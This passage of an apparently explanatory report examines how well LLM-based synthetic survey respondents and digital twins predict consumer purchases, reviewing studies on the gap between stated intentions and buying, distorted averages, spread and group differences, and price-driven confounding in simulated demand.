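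These inputs are only illustrative. The .53 is the average from Sheppard and colleagues' review, which mostly concerns differences between people, whereas a company choosing a concept needs the correlation across products. The .9 is a round number. GPT-4o's actual correlation with the human ratings in the Colgate study was .72. With .72 and .53, the formula gives a range from −.21 to .97, so it can't show that products with higher synthetic scores sell better. The lower limit is above zero only when r₁² + r₂² is greater than 1.

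The limits also don't show which values are likely. If the panel's disagreements with the survey are random, its correlation with purchases is r₁r₂, or about .48, slightly worse than the survey's .53. But the panel matches the survey if the two remainders, e and u, correlate at only about .14, and it does better if they correlate more strongly. Both limits equal .53 only when r₁ is exactly 1, in which case the panel inherits the survey's exact accuracy in ranking. Otherwise, its accuracy depends on whether it departs from the survey at random or in the direction of sales.

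### Information that a persona may not use

A model could have information about the say-do gap and still not use it when playing a consumer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found a similar problem in GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. GPT-4o could correctly describe a distribution of 70 percent A and 30 percent B, but when they asked it to produce answers from that distribution one at a time, it chose A in all 200 attempts.

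They then used 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. GPT-4o first answered each question as 100 different personas, and separately estimated in a single reply, without personas, how the population would answer. About 46 percent of the pooled persona answers would have to move to a different option to match the human answers, compared with 22 percent for the direct estimate. Matching the personas to the people who had answered each question didn't remove the difference.

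This supports the idea that asking a model about consumers can produce better information than asking it to act as one. But the benchmark was survey answers, so the experiment shows only that GPT-4o had information about what people say that its personas didn't reproduce. It doesn't show whether GPT-4o had similar information about what people buy.

Other studies also don't test whether models can predict purchases. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) tried telling models to predict a respondent's most likely survey answer instead of playing the respondent. Under both instructions, accuracy improved as the profile became more complete, but with diminishing gains. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in *Nature* by Ashokkumar and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted the results of many of 70 social science experiments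 surprisingly well. That shows a model can forecast how people respond to an experiment, but forecasting which of them will pay for a product is a different task.

*LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (2026) comes closer to testing the argument because it asks a model for the probability that each persona will buy at a given price. It then corrects those probabilities and adds a persona that never buys. A direct test would ask the same model for both a consumer's survey answer and that consumer's later purchase, and none of these studies does this.

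### Whether simulated consumers act on their answers

Kutzner and colleagues expect models to behave as if people did what they said, and they base this partly on a study by Choi and colleagues. The study used three surveys, two from the United States and one from South Korea, with a total of 1,571 participants. Participants rated the accuracy of false claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and then their own willingness to share them. The researchers asked a range of models the two questions separately and averaged the answers across models.

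| Topic | Correlation between belief and willingness to share: people | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | .61 | .93 |
| Climate change | .42 | .96 |
| Pandemic politics | .34 | .75 |

People sometimes share a claim they doubt, perhaps because it is funny, or keep quiet about one they believe. The simulated respondents did this much less. One likely reason is that a model generates its answers about belief and sharing from the same short profile, so little else can make them differ.

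Kutzner and colleagues describe these results as a link between belief and sharing behaviour, but Choi and colleagues measured willingness to share, which is another survey answer. The equivalent in shopping would be to compare liking a product with intending to buy it, without measuring purchases. The study makes the expectation more plausible but does not test it.

Simulated consumers may also follow through too often. People fail to take up an offer because they don't know about it, misunderstand it or can't manage the process. Kutzner and colleagues cite work by Kumar and colleagues (2025) showing that models trained to give helpful answers are hard to instruct to imitate these limitations. More generally, Harry and Feng (2026) prove in *Personas Are Not People* that, under two assumptions, a simulation built on fixed personas can't reproduce the part of a population's behaviour that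 is specific to its circumstances, however detailed the personas are. A company could add circumstances to the prompt, but it would have to know in advance how many customers will lose their jobs or find the shelf empty.

Personas don't always do what they say, though. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), a model told only that it was a student gave questionnaire answers indicating a moderate level of ADHD characteristics, but observers saw only slight signs of them in its writing. This gap between self-description and behaviour can't be a copy of a particular student's, because the prompt didn't describe one.

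Chen's simulated customers also showed more interest than the real customers who eventually didn't buy, even though those customers had often expressed reluctance in the conversation. A simulation that misses what people openly say has a replication error, in addition to any say-do gap it inherits.

### The models' own stated and revealed preferences

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) tested whether models follow the principles they endorse when they aren't playing a persona. The study used 23 general questions, each with several concrete scenarios. It compared how often a model chose a principle across ten wordings of the general question with how often it followed that principle in the scenarios. A model that endorses a principle nine times out of ten and follows it half the time has a deviation of .4. The average deviation was .371 for GPT-4.1 and .355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash,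 both since superseded. The study excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral replies to most of the general questions.

Some of these deviations aren't really inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. To save five people, it chose to swerve a car into one person, but not into two. Someone can accept sacrificing one person to save five and reject sacrificing two without contradiction. In another case, the model preferred the more attractive partner when playing Peter and the higher earner when playing Kate. That may reflect a stereotype, but synthetic respondents are meant to give different answers for different personas.

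Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that Gu and colleagues' scenarios were hypothetical, so even the "revealed" choices had no consequences. In their experiments, 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. Most picked the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. This is closer to a real choice, although the models spent no money and the experiments were not designed to measure a gap between stated and revealed preferences.

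Two other studies do find such a gap. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld et al., 2026) compared 25 models' descriptions of themselves with the advice they gave in 2,300 scenarios and found considerable differences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin et al., 2026) found that preferences estimated from models' choices described their later actions much better than their stated preferences did.

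The measured size of a model's say-do gap depends heavily on which answers the model is allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models, first from general questions and then from choices in dilemmas. When every question forced a choice between two options, the two rankings for Llama-3.1-405B correlated at about .2. Allowing the model to answer "equal" or "depends" to the general questions raised this to about .7. When those answers were also allowed in the dilemmas, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below, because they rarely chose between the two options.

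Even a large and stable inconsistency of this kind wouldn't reproduce the inconsistency of consumers. Suppose that 60 of 100 people say they will buy a product, but only 20 of those 60 do, and nobody else buys. Forty people have acted against their answers. Now suppose that 60 of 100 synthetic respondents also say yes, but each of the 100 has a 40 percent chance of doing the opposite of what it said when it reaches a simulated shop. On average, 24 of the 60 don't buy and 16 of the other 40 do, so the forecast is 52 purchases. That is more than twice the true figure, even though the synthetic respondents act against their answers as often as the people do.

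The consumer's gap has causes, such as having to pay, that affect some people and products more than others. To reproduce it, a model would have to say one thing and choose another for the same kinds of people, on the same products and in the same direction. Studies of models' own principles don't test this. At most, a model may share one of the causes, the wish to give socially desirable answers. Salecha and colleagues (2024), cited by Mahajan and colleagues, found that models, like people, tend to give such answers in surveys.

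### Which parts are established

A panel that reproduces a survey's percentages certainly also reproduces the gap between those percentages and sales. There is good evidence that surveys depart from purchases and that most developers have judged their panels against surveys. The claim that models can't do better because they learned from what people say is an inference, and its strongest form is weakened by the fact that training text also includes sales figures and behavioural research. The claim that simulated consumers act on their intentions more faithfully than people do is also an inference, because the best evidence for it compares two survey answers.

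A direct test would ask the same model three questions about the same products: whether a persona would buy, what share of people will say they would buy, and what share will buy. Suppose the answers for AuraFoam are 60, 60 and 30 percent, and 20 percent of people then buy it. The third answer is much closer than the first, but a forecaster could have got it by halving the survey score. Halving every score also leaves the products' ranking unchanged. To improve on an ordinary conversion rate, the model would have to predict which products have an unusually wide gap. The products would also have to go on sale after the model's training ended, so that its training data couldn't include the results.

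## Errors that synthetic respondents add in averages, spread and group differences

Synthetic panels rarely match a human survey exactly, so most of them add a replication error to the say-do gap. This error makes a sales forecast worse unless it runs in the opposite direction to the gap and is less than twice as large. Suppose 30 percent of people say they will buy a product and 25 percent do. A synthetic panel comes closer to sales than the human survey only if its figure is between 20 and 30 percent. Nearly all studies of replication error compare models only with survey answers, so the error's effect on a sales forecast usually has to be inferred.

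### Averages that are too high or too low

In September 2025, the survey company Verasight asked 1,519 American adults about coffee. Morris and Leff (2025), in *LLMs Misread Real Consumer Behavior*, then gave each person's demographic profile to GPT-5, since superseded, and asked it the same questions. The synthetic percentages differed from the human ones by an average of 19.8 points. (Verasight sells surveys, so it benefits from results like this one.)

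| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Drink coffee at least once a day | 56% | 91% |
| Never drink coffee | 17% | 0% |
| Bought coffee from Dunkin' in the past year | 47% | 92% |
| Have heard of Dunkin' | 87% | 100% |
| Have heard of Starbucks | 91% | 100% |

GPT-5's figure for Dunkin' is very probably further from actual purchases than the survey's. The survey relies on self-reports, and people often misremember what they bought, but GPT-5's figure would be closer to the truth only if more than 69.5 percent of Americans had bought coffee there.

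Morris and Leff also described six new autumn drinks to people and synthetic respondents and asked which one they would most like to buy. Among people, four of the drinks got between 18 and 21 percent each. Among synthetic respondents, 66 percent chose the same drink, a smoky pumpkin latte called Autumn Ember. Nobody sold these drinks, so the effect on a sales forecast is unknown, but a company that trusted the synthetic panel would have seen a clear winner even though people were divided.

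In an earlier Verasight test on political questions, the average error was only 3.0 points. Morris and Leff think this is because demographics and party loyalty predict political answers well, whereas age, race and region are weak predictors of who drinks coffee. If they are right, good results on opinion polls are weak evidence that a panel will be accurate about groceries.

Averages can also be too high when the models can't have seen the data. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an unpublished 2010 experiment in which Koreans imagined a weekly grocery shop and responded to 12 promotions for three brands of instant noodles. The synthetic respondents from four of the ten models all said they would buy noodles under every promotion. Their error was 4.8 percentage points, which implies that about 95 percent of people had said they would buy. If those people were overstating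 their purchases, the models widened the gap between stated and actual buying, but by no more than 5 points.

In the Colgate-Palmolive study, by contrast, the models gave lower purchase intentions than people did, which would bring them closer to actual sales if people had overstated their intentions. Models' average answers can therefore be higher or lower than people's, and a downward correction that suits one product category could be wrong for another.

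Election polls can be checked against behaviour because the results are public. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic and real polls with the votes in 14 Senate races. The synthetic polls missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points (root mean square error), while averages of real polls from the same day missed it by 6.4. Adding an unrelated error of about 5.3 points to the real polls' errors would produce an error as large as the synthetic polls' (6.4² + 5.3² ≈ 8.3²). Fourteen races are a small sample, and the result may not apply to shopping.

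### Answers that vary too little

Moon and colleagues also asked how many packs of noodles people would buy. They compared the synthetic and human answers using the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average number of packs by which the synthetic answers would have to change to match the human distribution. If half the people want one pack and half want nine, a synthetic panel in which everyone wants five has the right average but a distance of four packs.

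In predicting the number of packs, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was about 1.5 packs away from the human distribution. A simple benchmark that ignored the promotion and always gave the human answers pooled across all 12 promotions was only 0.64 packs away. The models were much better at choosing brands. The best of them, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, was off by 5.5 percentage points per brand, compared with 18 for the benchmark. Newer models have replaced both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

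Lost spread doesn't change a forecast of total volume if the average number of packs is right. It can matter a great deal when a forecaster applies a different conversion rate to each answer on an intention scale. In the AuraFoam example, 20 percent of people answered "definitely", 40 percent "probably" and the rest something lower, which gave a trial rate of 28.1 percent. Suppose a synthetic panel gives 60 percent "probably" and 40 percent "may or may not". Its average is 3.6, the same as the human average, and its top-two-box score is also the same, at 60 percent. But the forecast is now

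0.60 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.19

or 19 percent, because the panel contains none of the keen people who made up more than half of the expected buyers. The conversion rates already allow for human exaggeration, so the lower figure isn't a useful correction for the say-do gap. With the evenly spaced rates from Morrison's model, both panels would give about 28 percent.

### How well a twin predicts its own person

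Averages and distributions don't show whether a model can predict individual customers. Researchers can test this with Twin-2K-500, a data set that Toubia and colleagues published. Participants spent an average of 145 minutes across four sessions answering about 500 questions. Over half of the questions were about personality, and others covered reasoning ability, economic preferences and reactions to prices.

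In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited these people back for 19 new preregistered studies and put the same questions to their twins. The studies had 1,784 participants and measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. The main model was GPT-4.1, which has since been superseded. *Science Advances* published the paper in September 2026.

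They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or .83. They also calculated the correlation across people for each outcome, which shows whether people who give higher answers tend to have twins that do too.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
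|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | .629 | .00 |
| Nothing about the person | .734 | .08 |
| 14 demographic facts | .746 | .15 |
| All 500 answers | .748 | .20 |

Giving a model a person's 500 answers raised accuracy by only .014 over a model that knew nothing about the person, and the gain over a model given 14 demographic facts was not statistically significant. The 500 answers improved the correlation between predicted and actual responses more. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two people who answer 2 and 4. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while twins might answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the twins put the two people in the right order.

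Even so, a correlation of .20 is of little use for picking customers. Suppose a company wants to find the 20 percent of its customers who are keenest on a product, and all the scores are normally distributed. If it picks the 20 percent with the highest twin scores, about 28 percent of those it picks will be among the keenest, compared with about 26 percent using demographic personas and 20 percent using a random draw.

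The twins' averages were also off, by 0.35 human standard deviations for a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues calculate that a survey of about ten people would estimate the average roughly as accurately. Almost all of the outcomes were survey answers, so they don't say whether the twins were further from actual behaviour than people's own answers were.

### The five distortions

Peng and colleagues call their twins "funhouse mirrors" because the errors followed five patterns, which they looked for after seeing the disappointing results.

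Insufficient individuation means that the twins' answers stay too close to those of the underlying model. They varied less than people's answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were .175 of the scale away from those of a model with no information about the person, but .252 away from the person's own. Some of that .252 is unavoidable, because people don't always give the same answer twice. In the original Twin-2K-500 tests, the twins' accuracy was 72 percent, which was 88 percent of people's consistency with their own earlier answers. That consistency was therefore about 82 percent, so people differed from their earlier answers by about .18 of the scale. Those tests used different questions, but a comparison that allowed for people's inconsistency would probably make the twins look somewhat better.

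Stereotyping means relying too heavily on demographics. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, which carries the journal's press release, gives the example of a twin that answers as an average woman instead of a particular one. The twins were only .132 away from personas built from demographic facts alone. Stereotyping and insufficient individuation both make it harder to find likely buyers, but they don't necessarily change a forecast of total sales, since individual errors can cancel out.

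The twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views, a pattern called representation bias. A forecast for a budget product would therefore be less reliable than one for a luxury, though the study doesn't show whether the budget forecast would be too high or too low.

The ideological biases have a clearer direction. Compared with their human counterparts, the twins expressed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm. They also rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. If this carries over to products, a synthetic panel will overstate enthusiasm for new technology. For gadgets that people already overrate in surveys, the panel's answers would then be even further from actual sales.

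Descriptive evidence in the study suggests that the twins also gave more socially desirable answers than people did. The twins tracked individuals less well when social desirability was at stake. People already exaggerate their support for sustainable products, so a panel that exaggerates further would widen the gap between what people say and what they buy.

Hyper-rationality is the tendency of synthetic respondents to know more and reason better than real people. The twins perfectly answered factual questions that many people got wrong, including questions about fees and surcharges. A synthetic shopper that spots every surcharge might reject a product that real customers buy without reading the small print, and the panel would then predict too few sales. It might also notice benefits that customers overlook, which would raise the forecast, so the overall effect is unknown.

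### Differences between groups

A synthetic panel can get the overall total right and still be wrong about every group, which matters because companies often want to know which customers to target. Smith and five colleagues at the Pew Research Center, a non-profit polling organisation, tested digital twins against opinion polls in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026). The twins estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In a chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), they add that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

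Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured the exaggeration. They asked four models questions from a survey of American attitudes and a survey of values in 63 countries, and calculated the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

η² = variation between groups / total variation

Political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in the models' answers.

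That ratio can mislead, because it also rises when answers within a group become more alike. Suppose two equal groups give a product average ratings of 3.4 and 3.6, with a standard deviation of 1 inside each group. Group membership explains about 1 percent of the variation. If a model gives averages of 3.45 and 3.55 with a standard deviation of 0.1 inside each group, the share rises to 20 percent, although the model has halved the difference between the groups.

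Chen and colleagues therefore also compared the groups' answers directly. The models made the gaps between groups two to four times as large as the real ones. A team using the models to find the group most inclined towards some attitude would have picked the wrong one in 50 percent of the American cases and 72 percent of the international ones. It is easy to pick the wrong one of 63 countries, and the mistake may matter little when the leading countries have similar scores. But in up to 41 percent of the international cases, the models also showed a large gap where people hardly differed.

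Suchecki and Florès found the same excess with a measure that avoids the problem with the ratio. They divided the variation due to the persona by the total human variation, and the result was 2.4 times as large as in people for GPT-5-mini and 3.2 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Other studies found that synthetic groups were too similar to one another. The Nielsen Norman Group, which trains and advises product designers, asked 604 technology and design professionals and 120 synthetic respondents from a commercial platform what they would call a certain kind of design research. Its report, *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents* (October 2026), says that 84 percent of the synthetic respondents used a term related to "UX" (user experience), compared with about 70 percent of people, and that the synthetic respondents gave far fewer distinct answers. The gap was reportedly much wider among product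 managers, at 93 percent of the synthetic ones and 44 percent of the real ones, so the panel missed most of what set product managers apart. The platform sometimes reworded the question, which may have contributed to these differences.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. Depending on the topic, the models compressed or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. On some questions about lived experience, such as access to services, they erased the differences. Across all the questions, giving every group the survey's overall average would have been more accurate than using the models' estimates.

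The same mechanism could exaggerate some group differences and erase others. Suppose a model gives every persona the most common answer in its group. If 55 percent of younger people and 45 percent of older people like a product, all the young personas will like it and none of the old ones will, so a 10-point difference becomes 100 points. If the human figures are 80 and 55 percent, all the personas in both groups will like it, and the 25-point difference disappears. Real models are usually less extreme, but GPT-4o behaved much like this in Jang and colleagues' experiment.

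How much exaggerated group differences distort a sales forecast depends on whom the company plans to sell to. Suppose a survey finds that 80 percent of young city-dwellers and 40 percent of everyone else say they will buy AuraFoam, and the two groups are equal in size. A synthetic panel that gives 100 and 20 percent still matches the survey's average of 60 percent. But if the company sells only to young city-dwellers, its forecast starts 20 points above a survey figure that was probably already too high. For everyone else, the panel's figure is 20 points below the survey's, which could bring the forecast closer to actual sales if people overstate their intentions.

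### Attitudes that fit together too neatly

People hold combinations of opinions that no stereotype would predict. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, tested whether synthetic respondents do too, by comparing 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a large American study of attitudes. They calculated how much of the variation in answers to 52 questions could be explained by a single underlying dimension, such as a left-right scale in politics.

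That single dimension explained substantially more of the variation in the synthetic answers than in the human ones, and the models missed much of the weaker structure. Holding demographic traits constant weakened the links between attitudes far more in the synthetic answers than in the human ones, so the extra consistency came largely from the traits given to the persona. Suchecki and Florès found a similar pattern in Europe, where human answers to 15 questions varied along the equivalent of nearly ten independent dimensions and synthetic answers along about five.

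This can inflate the apparent market for a product that combines two features, even if the panel is right about each feature separately. Suppose that 40 percent of people want recycled packaging, 40 percent want a strong scent, and the two preferences are unrelated. Then 16 percent want both. If a synthetic panel tends to give both preferences to the same respondents, up to 40 percent of them will want both. A company planning a strongly scented product in recycled packaging could then overestimate the number of people who want both features by a factor of up to 2.5. If the two preferences are more closely related in real shoppers than in the panel, the estimate would be too low, but evidence on social attitudes suggests that this is less common. No one has yet measured the effect on purchases.

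### Better prompts

Defenders of synthetic panels can fairly object that many of these tests used crude methods. Verasight's prompt told GPT-5 to think step by step about how each demographic trait should affect the answer, which is likely to produce stereotyped answers. In the noodle study, asking models to reason before answering made their distributions less like the human ones. Showing the promotions as images and listing the persona's traits in a structured format both helped. So the 19.8-point error in the coffee survey may be larger than a careful company would get.

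When Chen and colleagues asked each model for the probability of every answer instead of a single choice, the pooled distributions came much closer to the human ones. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), the distance for American attitudes fell from .056–.090 to .011–.023. A company that only needs percentages can probably recover much of the lost spread this way. But even with this prompt, no model predicted individual answers better than a simple table of what people with the same demographics usually say.

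Longer personas are a less reliable remedy. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-weight models on more than 70,000 answers to the World Values Survey in the United States. Personas with several attributes brought no clear overall improvement and often made the match with real answers worse, especially for underrepresented groups. DAPLab, a Columbia University research group that includes Peng and Toubia, reports that richer persona descriptions made simulated answers more progressive.

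### Better data and newer models

Information that respondents give about related subjects seems to help more. In a second test, Morris and Leff added each respondent's coffee habits to the persona. The average error fell from 20 points to 9 on a question about Starbucks' prices and from 18 to 11 on the autumn drinks. They describe the second improvement as a halving, but it is about 39 percent. Some answers were still off by around 30 points. Bain reports that synthetic respondents built from demographic and attitudinal data matched a survey on GLP-1 drugs about as well as its digital twins had matched the conjoint study.

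The most thorough evidence comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). Its revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a model from 2026. An AI interviewer questioned 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and they also completed surveys, experiments and games played for real money. The study then compared simulations based only on demographics with simulations based on each person's interview and survey answers, leaving out the answers being predicted.

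On the General Social Survey, demographic simulations gave the person's answer 60.4 percent of the time, barely better than always choosing the most common answer (59.3 percent). Interviews and surveys together raised this to 72.8 percent. When the same people took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 79.5 percent of the time. The richer data also reduced most of the distortions:

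| | Demographics only | Interview and survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in averages, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread of answers, relative to people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Variation explained by a single dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Correlation between attitudes and ideology | .57 | .38 | .26 |
| Excess rationality in money games | .042 | .043 | .013 |

Park and colleagues also repeated some of the tests that Peng and colleagues' twins had failed. Simulations based on demographics agreed with a generic simulation 75 percent of the time and with the person they represented 61 percent of the time. Simulations based on interviews and surveys agreed with the generic simulation less often, 64 percent of the time, and with the person more often, 73 percent. The two teams used different models, questions and source data, so it isn't clear which difference accounts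 for the better result. Peng and colleagues mention that a start-up, Simile, has raised $100 million on the basis of the interview method, so investors also have a financial stake in this research.

Switching to a newer model has not reliably removed these errors. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, but got their best correlation, .23, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the larger models exaggerated the influence of demographics at least as much as the smallest one. Park and colleagues found that, with only demographic facts, the older GPT-4o kept more of the spread in human answers than Claude Opus 5.5, although richer data did less to correct GPT-4o's averages. Training is more promising. Park and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions,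 which raised its accuracy to 75.2 percent, compared with 62.2 percent when the same training used only demographics as background.

Such data are expensive. Each participant in Park and colleagues' study received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, so a company would have to reuse the same twins for many questions to recover the cost.

The improvement also didn't extend to the five money games, the tasks that most resembled a purchase. People decided how much to keep, share or risk, and their choices affected what they earned. Demographic simulations missed those choices by an average of 27 percent of the scale, and simulations with interviews and surveys missed them by 29 percent, not a significant difference. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 28 percent. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people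 express without showing how they act when money is at stake. Sharing money with a stranger is very different from buying body wash, but these results fit the concern that more self-reports bring a synthetic panel closer to what people say but not to what they do.

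## How synthetic respondents react to a changed price or message

### Why matching today's answers isn't enough

Companies often run surveys to learn how much a change, such as a lower price or a new claim on the label, would affect purchases. A synthetic panel can match people's current answers exactly and still mispredict the effect of the change.

Suppose AuraFoam costs $3 to make and sells for $6, and 30 percent of both a human panel and a synthetic panel say they will buy it. At $5, 36 percent of the human panel and 48 percent of the synthetic panel say so. If customers act as the human panel says, the price cut lowers profit per 100 people from 30 × $3 = $90 to 36 × $2 = $72. The synthetic panel's answers predict a rise to 48 × $2 = $96, so a company that relied on them would cut the price and earn less.

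Similarly, in Moon and colleagues' noodle study, the four models whose synthetic respondents accepted every promotion came close to the human answers but couldn't show which promotion worked best.

The earlier way of splitting the error also works for changes. If Δ is the difference between one price or message and another, then

ΔL − ΔB = (ΔL − ΔS) + (ΔS − ΔB)

If the say-do gap is the same number of points at both prices, it cancels out in the second bracket. But the gap may well differ between prices. For the five body-wash shoppers in the earlier example, cutting the price from $5.99 to $3.99 would raise the number who say they would buy by two, but the number who actually buy by four.

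Even a constant gap can change the decision. If the share of people who buy AuraFoam is 20 points lower than the share who say they will, the human panel's figures become 10 percent at $6 and 16 percent at $5. The company then earns $30 at the current price and $32 at the lower one, so the price cut pays after all.

### What a model assumes when the price changes

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2025), Gui and Toubia found that changing the price in a prompt also changes what the model assumes about details the prompt leaves out. They took one top-selling product, such as Coca-Cola or Tylenol, from each of 40 categories of packaged goods and varied its price from zero to twice the regular level in steps of 20 percent. They then asked GPT-4o mini, since superseded, to fill in missing details about the shopping trip. At higher prices, the model also gave higher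 figures for what the customer had paid last time, what a competing product cost and how many days remained before the product expired.

In real shops, the prices of similar products often go together, since a shop that charges more for one cola probably charges more for the others. In a pricing experiment, however, only the price being tested should change. Experimenters can achieve this with people by assigning prices at random, because each person's shopping history is already fixed. A synthetic customer exists only in the prompt, so a changed price can also change what the model assumes about who the customer is and where she is shopping. The comparison between prices then mixes the effect of the price with the effects of these other changes, a problem called confounding.

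Let u stand for everything the prompt leaves out. The company wants to know

Σ(u) P(buy | price, u) × P(u)

in which the mix of circumstances, P(u), is the same at every price. The model's answers may instead reflect

Σ(u) P(buy | price, u) × P(u | price)

in which the mix depends on the price.

Suppose AuraFoam is sold in equal numbers of discount and upmarket shops. In discount shops, 30 percent of customers buy it at $6 and 20 percent at $9. In upmarket shops, where rival brands cost more, the figures are 60 and 50 percent. Raising the price therefore lowers the purchase rate by 10 points in both kinds of shop, and overall demand falls from 45 to 35 percent. Now suppose the model assigns an 80 percent probability to a discount shop when the price in the prompt is $6, and an 80 percent probability to an upmarket shop when it is $9. Its simulated demand rises from 36 to 44 percent, even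 though its purchase rates for each kind of shop are correct.

Real customers may guess things from a price, such as taking a high price as a sign of quality, and a good simulation should include those guesses. To find out whether the model infers more from a price than real customers do, researchers have to compare its answers with those of people who saw the same prices.

### The comparison with people

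Gui and Toubia recruited 1,000 people from a panel representative of the US population and excluded nine under rules set in advance. Each person saw all 40 products, each at a randomly chosen price, and said which they would buy. The benchmark therefore measures stated purchase intention, not actual purchases, with about 90 answers for each product at each price.

On average, people's demand fell as the price rose. The demand simulated by GPT-4o mini first rose and then fell. Including a price of zero might have skewed the model's answers, but the pattern remained when the researchers left it out. If the simulated curve were accurate, some price cuts would reduce demand.

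People answered 40 questions in a row, while the model answered each one separately. Seeing so many prices may have made people more attentive to price, though that seems unlikely to explain a curve that slopes the wrong way. It is less clear whether the model's assumptions about rival prices and past purchases caused the odd curve. The model filled in these details when asked, but it may not have relied on the same guesses when deciding whether to buy. The remedies Gui and Toubia tried provide some evidence on this.

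### The remedies and their costs

The most familiar remedy is to give the model a customer persona. Gui and Toubia had the model invent 500 customers for each product without telling it the price, then tested every price on those same customers. This improved the demand curve but didn't fully correct it. A persona that fixes a customer's age and income doesn't specify what kind of shop she is in, so the model can still infer that from the price.

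Specifying the rival's price in the prompt removes one of those guesses, but it made the simulated customers consider only price, an effect psychologists call focalism. When the prompt set the price of a competing cola at $8.26, the regular price of a 12-pack of Coca-Cola, they bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost $8.26 or less and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't notice a rival's price, and many have a favourite brand. A company relying on this demand curve would charge exactly what its rival does, since a lower price would gain no customers and a higher one would lose them all. Giving different customers different rival prices would smooth the curve, but it would then no longer describe any particular shop.

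Giving the model more facts about each customer first reduced its error and then increased it. The benchmark was a repeat of the price survey on the Twin-2K-500 panel. With 14 demographic facts, the model's purchase rates were off by an average of 22.5 points. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money cut the error to 9.7 points. As the researchers added measures of risk aversion, financial literacy, environmental attitudes and personality, the error climbed back to about 19 points. Gui and Toubia suggest that focalism may be responsible here too. They added the measures in only one order, so the test can't show which ones increased the error. Because extra facts can make the predictions worse, a company would need human answers to know when to stop adding them.

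Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to tell the model about the experiment. They revised the prompt to explain that the price was drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer saw only one price. Researchers normally hide such details from human participants, who might otherwise try to give the answers the experimenter wants. Revealing them improved the predictions of every GPT model tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by 1 to more than 60 percent, though newer models have since replaced all of them.

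This remedy costs almost nothing, but the improved predictions can still be poor. GPT-4o mini's average error fell from 53 to 40 points. Answering "50 percent" for every product and price would have been more accurate than its original predictions.

The revised prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting what customers do. Some of the improvement may come from this new role rather than from the information about random prices, especially since Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o described a population better than it role-played one. Either way, a company that adopts this remedy is asking a model for a forecast, not using synthetic respondents in the usual sense.

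Further training reduced the error much more. Gui and Toubia trained GPT-4o mini on people's answers about three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. The error fell to 13.4 points with the original prompt, and to 11.3 points when both training and testing used the revised one. This training requires a survey of about 1,000 people, which many companies hope to avoid, and it teaches the model what people say they will buy rather than what they buy.

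Explaining the random prices mattered most when the training data were mixed. After the researchers added Amazon purchase histories, which record what people bought but not what they turned down, the error rose to 23.3 points with the original prompt but was 12.0 with the revised one. Describing where each set of data came from apparently helped the model distinguish the experiment from ordinary shopping.

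### Whether better models will solve the problem

Gui and Toubia argue that a more capable model won't remove the problem by itself, because the prompt is ambiguous. "The product is priced at $9. Do you buy it?" could mean "What happens if we set the price at $9?" or "What do customers do in places where the price happens to be $9?" These questions have different correct answers, so a model that gives one answer to the prompt must be wrong about one of them.

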